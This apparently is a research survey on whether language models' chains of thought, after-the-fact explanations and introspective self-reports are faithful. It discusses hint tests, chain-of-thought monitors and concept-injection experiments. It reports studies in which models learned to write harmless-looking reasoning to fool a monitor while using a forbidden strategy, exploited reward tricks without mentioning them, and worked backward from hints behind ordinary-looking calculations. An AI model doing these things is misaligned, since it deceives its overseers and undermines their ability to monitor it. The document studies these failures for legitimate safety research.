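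Scalena and colleagues conclude that this later text has little or no influence. They tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When a fifth of the numbers before the boundary were altered, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. But the comparison is uneven, because the later text was removed when the early numbers were altered, while the early text was left intact when the later numbers were altered. Altering half of the later numbers also changed more than a quarter of the answers. And an answer that stays the same after a check finds no mistake might still have changed if the check had found one.

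The researchers also trained a small program to detect when the model had settled on an answer, based on its internal activity. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened the text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. All these results come from questions where reasoning made the right answer much more likely. The researchers excluded questions that the model could answer without reasoning, where even more of the text might have been unnecessary.

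Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed sentences from models' written reasoning one at a time. They call a sentence, or step, necessary if the answer changes without it. For Claude Opus 4.6, removing a single step changed the answer to a medical question less than 2% of the time. They describe reasoning like this as decorative, but their test doesn't fully support that description, because another step may contain the same information, or the model may work it out again. For example, if the line that gives a triangle's third side as 13 is deleted, the next line may still contain 5 + 12 + 13. Written reasoning as a whole clearly mattered for Kimi-K2.5, which got 2% of school mathematics problems right when it had to answer directly and 96% when it reasoned in writing, yet only about 1% of its steps were necessary.

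A correct answer does not show whether the model used the steps it wrote down. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identify which earlier steps would justify each new one, then measure how much the model's predictions depend on those steps and how much on other earlier text. The unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), where D₁ is the dependence on the other text and D₂ is the dependence on the justifying steps. In the triangle example, a model that relied on an earlier remark about answers usually being round numbers would have a higher D₁. Across mathematics and reading questions, the unfaithful share was higher when the model was less certain, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

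Looking inside the model can reveal problems that none of these tests would catch. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and his co-authors gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that found a cosine of 0.8 and used it to reach 4. But its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hinted 4 to the cosine that would produce it. The written calculation would look ordinary to a reader, and changing the 0.8 might well have changed the answer.

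### Whether reinforcement learning helps

Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, usually with a reward based on the final answer. This could make the written reasoning more or less faithful. A model that actually uses its written steps may get more answers right, so training could strengthen the link between the steps and the answer. But this reward doesn't require the text to mention every influence on the answer.

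There is evidence that training a model to reason makes its written reasoning more faithful. Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. But the two models' training differed in more than one way, so the gap may have other causes. Chen and co-authors measured the effect of the training more directly. Their summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, reports that rewarding correct answers made the reasoning only slightly more faithful, and that the benefit soon levelled off.

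Basu and Chakraborty make a stronger claim, that only models trained by reinforcement learning reason faithfully. Part of their evidence is circular, because xAI has not disclosed how it trained the reasoning version of Grok 4 and they classified it by its behaviour. Their best result also looks doubtful. When OpenAI's o4-mini classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing a step from its reasoning changed its answer 88% of the time, and a single step on its own reproduced the answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two answers would reproduce it about half the time, so the most likely explanation is that many of the replies contained no usable answer. The result for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, where more than 90% of steps were necessary, doesn't have this problem.

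By contrast, Basu and Chakraborty cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that training on correctness alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Chen and co-authors trained models on tasks that could be won by an illegitimate trick. The models learned the tricks but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases, according to Young. Rewarding the reasoning text directly can make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and co-authors in which the reward also depended on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still using the forbidden strategy.

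These studies don't all measure the same thing, so their results can't simply be combined. One explanation that would fit most of them is that training first teaches a model to use its written steps, and further training on answers alone then does nothing to keep those steps complete. Testing this would require following one model through its whole training with several measures at once, which nobody has yet done.

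### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer without further checks. To see how researchers use chains of thought, they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject. They found that 217 relied on a chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. The count doesn't show how often chains of thought are wrong.

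Human experts also give reasons that aren't their real ones, so the standard may seem too high. Barez and his co-authors reply that people can check an expert's reasons against documents and other evidence, but seldom check a chain of thought this way. Training can also teach a model to keep its stated reasons apart from what drives its answers, as Baker's experiment did. Barez and his co-authors would still keep chain of thought, which they consider useful for communication and monitoring.

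*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is concerned with monitoring. It treats the chain of thought more as a scratchpad than as an account of the reasoning. A model can use a Stanford professor's opinion without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising when the model doesn't mention him. But when a task is too hard to do without notes, some trace of the work has to appear in the text.

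To test this, the researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice letters, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. One clue was an email exchange in which the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. The researchers first asked each model to solve the clues without written reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring reasoning if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less. By this test, the three kinds of hint that METR had taken from Anthropic's experiments required no reasoning.

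In 21,272 runs with clues that did require reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. This shows that the reasoning appears in the text, but not that the text describes it honestly. Showing the steps was enough to pass, so a model that worked through the clue's arithmetic but claimed to have seen it in a dream would have passed. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues.

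The experiment covered three models from 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B) and one kind of task. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used an artificial prompt to make them use the clues reliably. This prompt may also have made them mention the clues more. Arav Dhoot has since tested eleven models from six families and likewise found that unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly on easy tasks.

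METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the prompt and decide whether the model had used a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one. Even for the easiest clues it caught about 99%, although the models often failed to mention them. A flag from this detector is thus about 26 times as likely when there was a clue as when there was none. If one answer in a hundred rested on a hidden clue, though, the probability that a flagged answer did so would still be only

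0.01 × 0.993 / (0.01 × 0.993 + 0.99 × 0.038) ≈ 21%.

The design probably made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. The model couldn't solve the problems without a clue, so when it used one, its text was unlikely to contain a convincing solution. When a hint only tips a close decision, the written reasoning can still be convincing. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can influence a series of small choices that each look reasonable, so a search for faulty logic finds nothing. Suppose a manager asks a model to compare two job applicants and mentions that she liked the first one. The model may then give more weight to experience, where the first applicant is stronger, although it would have given more weight to qualifications if she had preferred the second. The essay argues that such nudges are too weak to support complex scheming,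 so monitoring remains nearly as valuable. That may be right, but the second applicant could still lose the job because of a remark that isn't in the reasoning.

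## The reasons a model gives after it has answered

The manager who had a model compare two job applicants can also ask it why it preferred the first. It might reply that the first applicant has more experience. A reason that a model gives after answering is a self-explanation. Unlike a chain of thought, it can't have influenced the answer, because the model wrote it afterwards.

The model starts a new computation to write the reply. It reads the two applications, the manager's remark and its own answer, and calculates which words are likely to follow her question. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever produced the answer. The model could work out a plausible reason from the answer alone, and so could anyone else who had read the applications.

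A model may still have access to some trace of the real cause of its answer, because when it writes a word it can draw on its internal activity at earlier points in the text, including the point where it gave the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *From Plausible to Actionable* when they argue that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. Only experiments can show whether an explanation uses that trace.

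### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry the 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 gives 95. Anthropic traced what Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it has to give the sum without writing out steps, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95.

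When asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to learn to do sums internally without such help, and nothing in its training required its explanations to match its method.

The explanation is a good argument that 95 is right, and a child could learn from it, but it is a poor account of how the model got there. The model would presumably have written the same explanation if it had used another method. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. That works for the sum but not for the job applicants, because the manager needs to know whether her own remark changed the decision. She can't learn that from a good argument for the first applicant, and such an argument may stop her from asking.

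One sum in one small model is limited evidence. Lindsey and colleagues present such cases as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts, and they warn that their selection is biased towards what their tools can detect. Those tools capture only part of the computation, so the model could also be doing some carrying that they miss. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who asks how the model got 95 may want to see how to do the sum. A newer model's description of its inner method would be weak evidence too, because its training data may include accounts of this experiment. It could then describe the two paths without any access to its own computation.

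### People who explain choices they did not make

Psychologists had found similar explanations in people long before. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave a pair's position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everybody said no.

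The same article reports an experiment in which 128 students judged a job applicant from her file. The researchers had varied details such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. For most judgements, the students' reports of what had influenced them were almost unrelated to what actually had. But the reports closely matched the guesses of people who knew only what kinds of detail the file contained. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common ideas about what influences people.

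Split-brain patients show the same thing more starkly. Surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., two pictures. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then picked out matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half had not seen the snow. When they asked him why he had picked those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

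In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter including those they reported later. One man given the wrong photograph said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

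A language model's explanation is like a person's in that it fits what the speaker can see of the choice and sounds like a normal reason for it. A choice blindness experiment is even easier to set up with a model, since the experimenter can type in an answer the model never gave and ask why it chose that answer.

But P.S. could not have spoken about the snow, because the surgeons had cut the connection. No such cut separates a model's explanation from its answer. Models are also much easier to test than people. The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the group, but some of those who chose the pair on the right would have chosen it anywhere, and they were correct to deny that position mattered. A researcher can give a model the same choice again as often as she likes, with the options rearranged and no memory of the first time, which is impossible with a shopper.

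### When the explanation leaves out a known cause

Eftekharizadeh gave three small open-weight models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. As in the hint tests on chains of thought, the sentence had a large effect, raising the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". They gave the expert as a reason in 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of their explanations. Qwen3-8B, which had the highest figure, mentioned the expert about five times as often when it rejected the expert's answer as when it followed it.

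The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, about 36 words, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. Even so, the models left out the main cause of many of their answers.

The model may have left out the expert's opinion because it ignored the expert while writing its reasons, or the opinion may have shaped those reasons without appearing in them. The text could be the same in either case, so transcripts alone can't show which is true. To find out, a researcher has to change the model's internal activity and see whether the explanation changes.

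Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the computation that gave the answer into the computation that wrote the explanation, and measured how far this shifted the probabilities of the explanation's next word. The shift was 0.194 when the activity came from a run in which the expert had named the same option, and 0.189 when it came from a run in which the expert had named a different one. Because the two shifts are so close, they are not good evidence that the explanation uses the expert's opinion. Almost any activity from another run would apparently have had a similar effect.

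Another experiment found a pattern of activity that showed almost perfectly which option the expert had named. In the most promising model, altering this pattern affected the explanation. But altering a control pattern, built the same way from scrambled labels so that it carried no information about the expert, had 61–76% as large an effect. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, although the edits being compared were of unequal size. Eftekharizadeh therefore leaves open whether the explanations used the expert's opinion. The failed tests cover only a few of the ways the opinion could have influenced the explanations.

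### Self-reports that follow the wording or the correct answer

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked four leading models of 2025 to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, a model had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool that was described as relieving "processing strain" but did nothing. After a model used this tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, even though none of the 200 runs succeeded.

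For Claude Opus 4.5, the drop was 1.48 points after the relief tool and zero after a tool with a neutral description. For GPT-5.1, the drops were 0.38 and 0.08, a much smaller difference that could be due to chance. An instruction to ignore the tool's wording made no clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, but Opus did not use the tool at all when given that instruction.

The experiment held the task fixed, but the description may have changed the model's internal state, much as a sugar pill can relieve real pain. Szeider says the results can't distinguish this from a false report. The ratings also describe a condition rather than give reasons for an answer. But they show that a few words about a useless tool can change what a model reports about itself, so a falling strain rating is no sign that the work is going better.

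Explanations of mistakes can be just as hard to interpret. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models read three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by a man of 45, a woman of 28 and a boy of 17, and tried to match each answer to its author. The boy had written the most formal one. In most versions of the test, the models learned the right answers after each attempt and then explained their choices.

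DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping, and 108 began by thanking the user. Yet when the models had only the three texts to go on, none was less accurate or more confident than DeepSeek V4. It got 23% of the matches right, where guessing would get a third, and stated an average confidence of 88%.

GPT-4o was right 25% of the time, almost the same as DeepSeek, but mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of its 114 explanations. The two models seem to differ in style, so these results don't show that self-criticism goes with bad judgement. The study also used only three texts and counted a word stem without analysing what each explanation meant. Each attempt was a separate conversation, so DeepSeek could not use its earlier self-criticism to improve its later answers.

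The confessions may have been correct, since the model probably did associate formal writing with adults. But it wrote them after learning that a 17-year-old had written the formal answer, and anyone who knew that could have given the same explanation. The confessions are therefore not evidence that the model can observe its own reasoning.

### Predicting the next answer from the explanation

Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and says that his age was the deciding factor. If that is right, it should be less inclined to give the same diagnosis for a much younger patient who is otherwise identical. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They made 7,000 pairs of similar questions, most of which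 differed in only one or two details. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted how the answering model would respond to the second question in each pair, once knowing only its answer to the first and once also knowing its explanation.

If a₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and a₁ the share with it, then

normalised simulatability gain = (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀).

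If explanations raise the share of correct predictions from 70% to 80%, the gain is (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 1/3. The predictors had been wrong 30% of the time, and the explanations removed a third of those errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. In percentage points, the explanations improved predictions by 3.8 to 10.8. They helped most on diabetes, with an average gain of 42.8%, and least on moral dilemmas, with 6.0%. These are averages, and for some models on some subjects the explanations didn't help or even made predictions worse.

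For the models whose results Mayne and colleagues list, 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Following its stated principle would have meant going straight again.

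Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. But for Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would give a gain of 77.8%, while its explanations gave 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

### Whether prediction shows faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related questions. By that definition, their result shows that models' explanations are faithful on average. It is weaker evidence if a faithful explanation must also match what produced the answer. Someone who knew no arithmetic could use the rule about carrying the 1 to predict Claude 3.5 Haiku's other sums very well, even though the model doesn't appear to add that way. The test can't distinguish between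 two methods that give the same answers.

The explanations might also help because they contain sensible reasoning about heart disease that any competent model could supply. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage, in points |
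|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Most of these models reason in writing before they answer, so their explanations may draw on that text. The Gemma models don't, but their own explanations still had a small advantage. In every family, though, an outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Similarly, in the experiment with the applicant's file, people who had never seen the file gave much the same reasons as those who had. But here the model does know a little more about itself than the outsider does.

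The researchers also varied whether the model wrote its answer or its explanation first. Explanations written first could have influenced the answer, so the result isn't purely about reasons given afterwards.

The test is good evidence that explanations reflect how a model tends to decide a certain kind of case, which is useful to a hospital that wants to know how the model will diagnose the next patient. The test is much weaker evidence about why the model gave a particular patient a particular diagnosis, which is what that patient would want to know.

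### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training never requires explanations to match what happened, a company could add training that does, but correct explanations to train on are hard to find. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained them by experiment in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one task, they attached hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B changed its answer when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

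On new questions, the trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would make a difference on only 8.6% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that it did on roughly half. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model, had the same training but got both parts right only 58.1% of the time when explaining Qwen. The trained copy may simply have been working out how it would answer without the hint, which a copy can do better than a different model can, but that would still be a sound way to reach the explanation.

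This advantage seems to depend on having similar internals rather than on being the same model. In another task, models learned to describe what particular patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B stood for. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and the less closely related Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

The training also changes the copy but not the model the copy explains. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense. If a company released the trained copy as its product, someone would have to check whether its explanations were still true of the copy.

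Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried a simpler method on two older models. To find which word in a sentence mattered most to a model's verdict, they blanked out each word in turn. The influence of a word w is

I(w) = p(verdict, given the whole sentence) − p(verdict, given the sentence without w).

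Suppose a model is 95% confident that "I hate waking up early" is negative, but only 40% confident when "hate" is removed. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55. The researchers trained the models to name the most influential word, then tested them by removing that word and checking whether the classification changed. On social media posts, the smaller model's success rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, and the larger one's from 14.0% to 25.5%. Training improved most of the other results, but on news articles the smaller model's success rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

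The test is harsh, so a 30% success rate is less poor than it sounds. If somebody writes that a film was dull, slow and far too long, removing "dull" leaves the verdict negative, even if "dull" was the right word to name. The words that the researchers used as correct answers for the smaller model passed the same test only 34% of the time.

Both methods can teach a model to report a cause only if it is of a kind that researchers already know how to measure. A model trained like the copy of Qwen3-8B might be able to tell the manager whether it would still have preferred the first applicant if she hadn't said she liked him. But she would have to ask about that remark, because this training doesn't teach a model to bring up a cause that nobody has mentioned.

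## What models report about their own internal states

The manager could also ask the model whether it had her remark in mind while it compared the applicants, or how sure it felt about the result. Its reply would be a state report, a model's statement about its own internal condition. Logs don't record such conditions, so she can't check the reply against one, as she could if an agent said it had run a test.

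Models have learned from a great deal of writing in which people describe their inner lives, including diaries, novels and interviews. A model could write "I felt a slight pull towards the first applicant" because a person in its position might say so, whether or not its internal activity contained anything like a pull. Further questions don't help, because the model can extend the description just as easily. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore argues that conversation alone isn't enough to distinguish introspection, the observation of one's own states, from confabulation.

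Even when a model reports its internal state correctly, it may be inferring that state from the visible text. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, describe a closer examination by Song and co-authors. After a request for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and after a request for a factual one it generally reported a low temperature. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

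### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. Two of them, accuracy and grounding, mean the same here as they did for the caretaker's note. A model that describes itself as a language model is accurate, but if it learned the phrase in training, the description isn't based on introspection.

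Internality means that the state must influence the report directly, not through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning the sea could infer from its own text that it is preoccupied with the sea, but any other reader of that text could infer the same about the model.

The last condition is metacognitive representation: the model must register something about its state before reporting it. Suppose a researcher stimulates the activity that represents love and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulated activity makes "love" the most likely next word. The sentence is true and depends on the state, but the model had not recognised the state before producing the word. Lindsey has no direct test for this condition, but he gets indirect evidence by asking the model whether it notices an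 unexpected thought, since a push towards the word "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

### Concept injection

To check a model's report of its internal state, a researcher has to know what state the model was in, so Lindsey creates the state himself. As a model processes a token, it calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of many successive stages, called layers. To find the pattern of activations for bread, Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracts the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". The difference, v, roughly represents the concept of bread.

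In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activity, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, he changes the activations h at the chosen layer to

h′ = h + α × v,

where α sets the strength of the injection. In control trials he asks the same question and injects nothing. The word "bread" appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model can't find it by reading.

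A trial counts as a success if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, they never claimed to detect anything. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so it wasn't simply making the model agreeable.

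With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. A correct detection is therefore at least six or seven times as likely after an injection as a false claim is without one. A denial is worth much less. If injections happen in half of the trials, and if all the failures are denials, then the probability of an injection after a denial is still

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

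In one failed trial the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey had injected the ocean.

These rates also depend on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. But only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

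Replies that correctly detect and name an injected thought usually also describe it in much more detail. After correctly reporting constellations, the model wrote that Orion and the Big Dipper were "appearing vividly in my processing". It compared another injected thought, poetry, to "a gentle intrusion or a whisper". Lindsey can confirm the detection and the concept, but not these descriptions. A person describing a sudden thought might use the same phrases. A reader who knows that the model got the concept right will be tempted to believe the descriptions too.

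### Why so many wrong guesses are "apple"

Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that a model noticed the injection, because a model pushed towards a word tends to write it. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), researchers wrote the start of the reply, including the claim to detect an injected thought, and had two models predict only the next word. After an injection of "lightning", both models ranked that word first. Without the injection, it ranked 18,967th in one and 25,338th in the other. Neither model had to notice anything, since the researchers had already written the claim of detection.

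Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts and two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

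If the model could partly identify the concept, its wrong answers should be close in meaning, such as "thunder" for lightning. Lederman and Mahowald found no such connection between the wrong answers and the concept. They conclude that the models can detect that something has happened without identifying what, and then answer with a common, concrete and pleasant word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

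A bare "yes" may also not show that a model detected an injection, since injections can make it say yes to unrelated questions. At one layer and strength, they led Qwen to report 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so some of those answers were specific to the question. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

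### A word the model didn't choose

Lindsey also tested a model's claims about what it had intended to say. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the reply, meaning he wrote it for the model, with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, which was as close to the truth as it could get when asked only about its intent, since Lindsey had written the word.

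He then repeated the experiment, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared in the reply. The model disowned "bread" less often. Injecting the pattern for another word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the pattern for "bread" after the word had appeared.

The text before the model's answer was the same in every version, so a model judging only by the text would have given the same answer each time. The model seems to compare the word with a stored trace of what it had been about to say. This is good evidence that "I meant to say that" can be based on something that happened inside the model.

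After the injection, however, the claim was false, because Lindsey had written the word. The model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people in the choice blindness experiment defended a face they had rejected. In one case the reason was so strange that the model retracted the claim. A claim of intention can therefore be some evidence of what a model was about to write, but the model's reason for it is hardly evidence at all. The experiment also tested only a single word from the previous turn, which is very different from a plan that an agent followed for an hour.

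### Detecting an injection or noticing an oddity

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that these experiments don't establish introspection in the strong sense the word suggests. They say this requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on something a person reading the conversation couldn't use. Aoki and colleagues illustrate this with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from what you say and how you look. The reports of temperature don't meet this requirement. Neither does an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations, because Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from the input. Concept injection does meet it, since the conversation doesn't mention the concept.

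Claims that models can control their internal states face the same difficulty. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while copying an unrelated sentence. Aoki and colleagues set a harder task, in which models had to repeat one fixed sentence and raise a score calculated from their activations without being told what the score measured. Across 50 attempts, the effects were small and differed between models and datasets, so the models showed no reliable control.

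Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, in which part of the model represents a fact about its other internal states, such as "my normal processing has been altered". Using those states isn't enough, because every calculation in the model does that. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain measurement exceeds a threshold. The rule might detect every injection, but few people would call that introspection.

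In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations alone but filled the start of the prompt with demands to talk about a concept and claims that the model was obsessed with it. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injected thought and nothing, it never reported an injection in ordinary control trials. It reported one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of gaslight trials.

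That answer is somewhat reasonable, because someone had just tried to plant an idea in the model and its only other option was to say that nothing had happened. The fairer test also lets the model answer that someone has manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered under one of two wordings.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
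|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Demanded the concept in the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, the model named the two kinds of interference almost equally often, and Singh and colleagues conclude that it can't reliably tell them apart. Still, it reported an injected thought 2.3 times as often after an injection as after a gaslight prompt. If all three kinds of trial were equally common, a report of an injected thought would be right about 58% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. The results varied widely between concepts, and with the other wording the model performed near chance. Its reports seem to depend mainly on whether something is unusual, and at most weakly on the cause.

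Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude because only Anthropic has access to its activations. For their main results, they injected at layer 2 of Llama's 80 layers, where the model did best. Lindsey injected much later in Claude, and such late changes may be easier to distinguish from changes to the text than ones made so close to the input. The Llama findings therefore don't contradict his success rate, but they show that such a rate could come from a general sensitivity to oddities.

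A model that fails Singh and colleagues' test may still be able to introspect. A person can notice sudden unease without knowing whether it came from the news or from too much coffee. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could likewise monitor its internal states without being able to identify their source, and that it could pass their test without such monitoring. They would give more weight to a signal that responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model then used, for instance to express more caution.

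### How prompts and training change the reports

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange, then stopped the injection and asked about it, so the model had to rely on a stored trace. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

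An injection made a "yes" about 1.5 times as likely with the plain question and about 50 times as likely with the document. Anyone who tried only the plain question would have concluded that the model couldn't detect injections. But the researchers also found a strong tendency towards "yes" in the intermediate layers, which faded in the last two or three layers.

The whole increase can't come from the document making the model more willing to say yes to anything, because false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Injections also barely changed the model's answers to obvious questions, although they shifted its answers to some misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under a different prompt, the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, almost always when the concept was programming but never when it was cats or bread.

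Other results support a more cautious reading. Qwen detected injections about as well when the prompt wrongly stated that researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently wasn't identifying the type of intervention. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had made Qwen's reports more reliable reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

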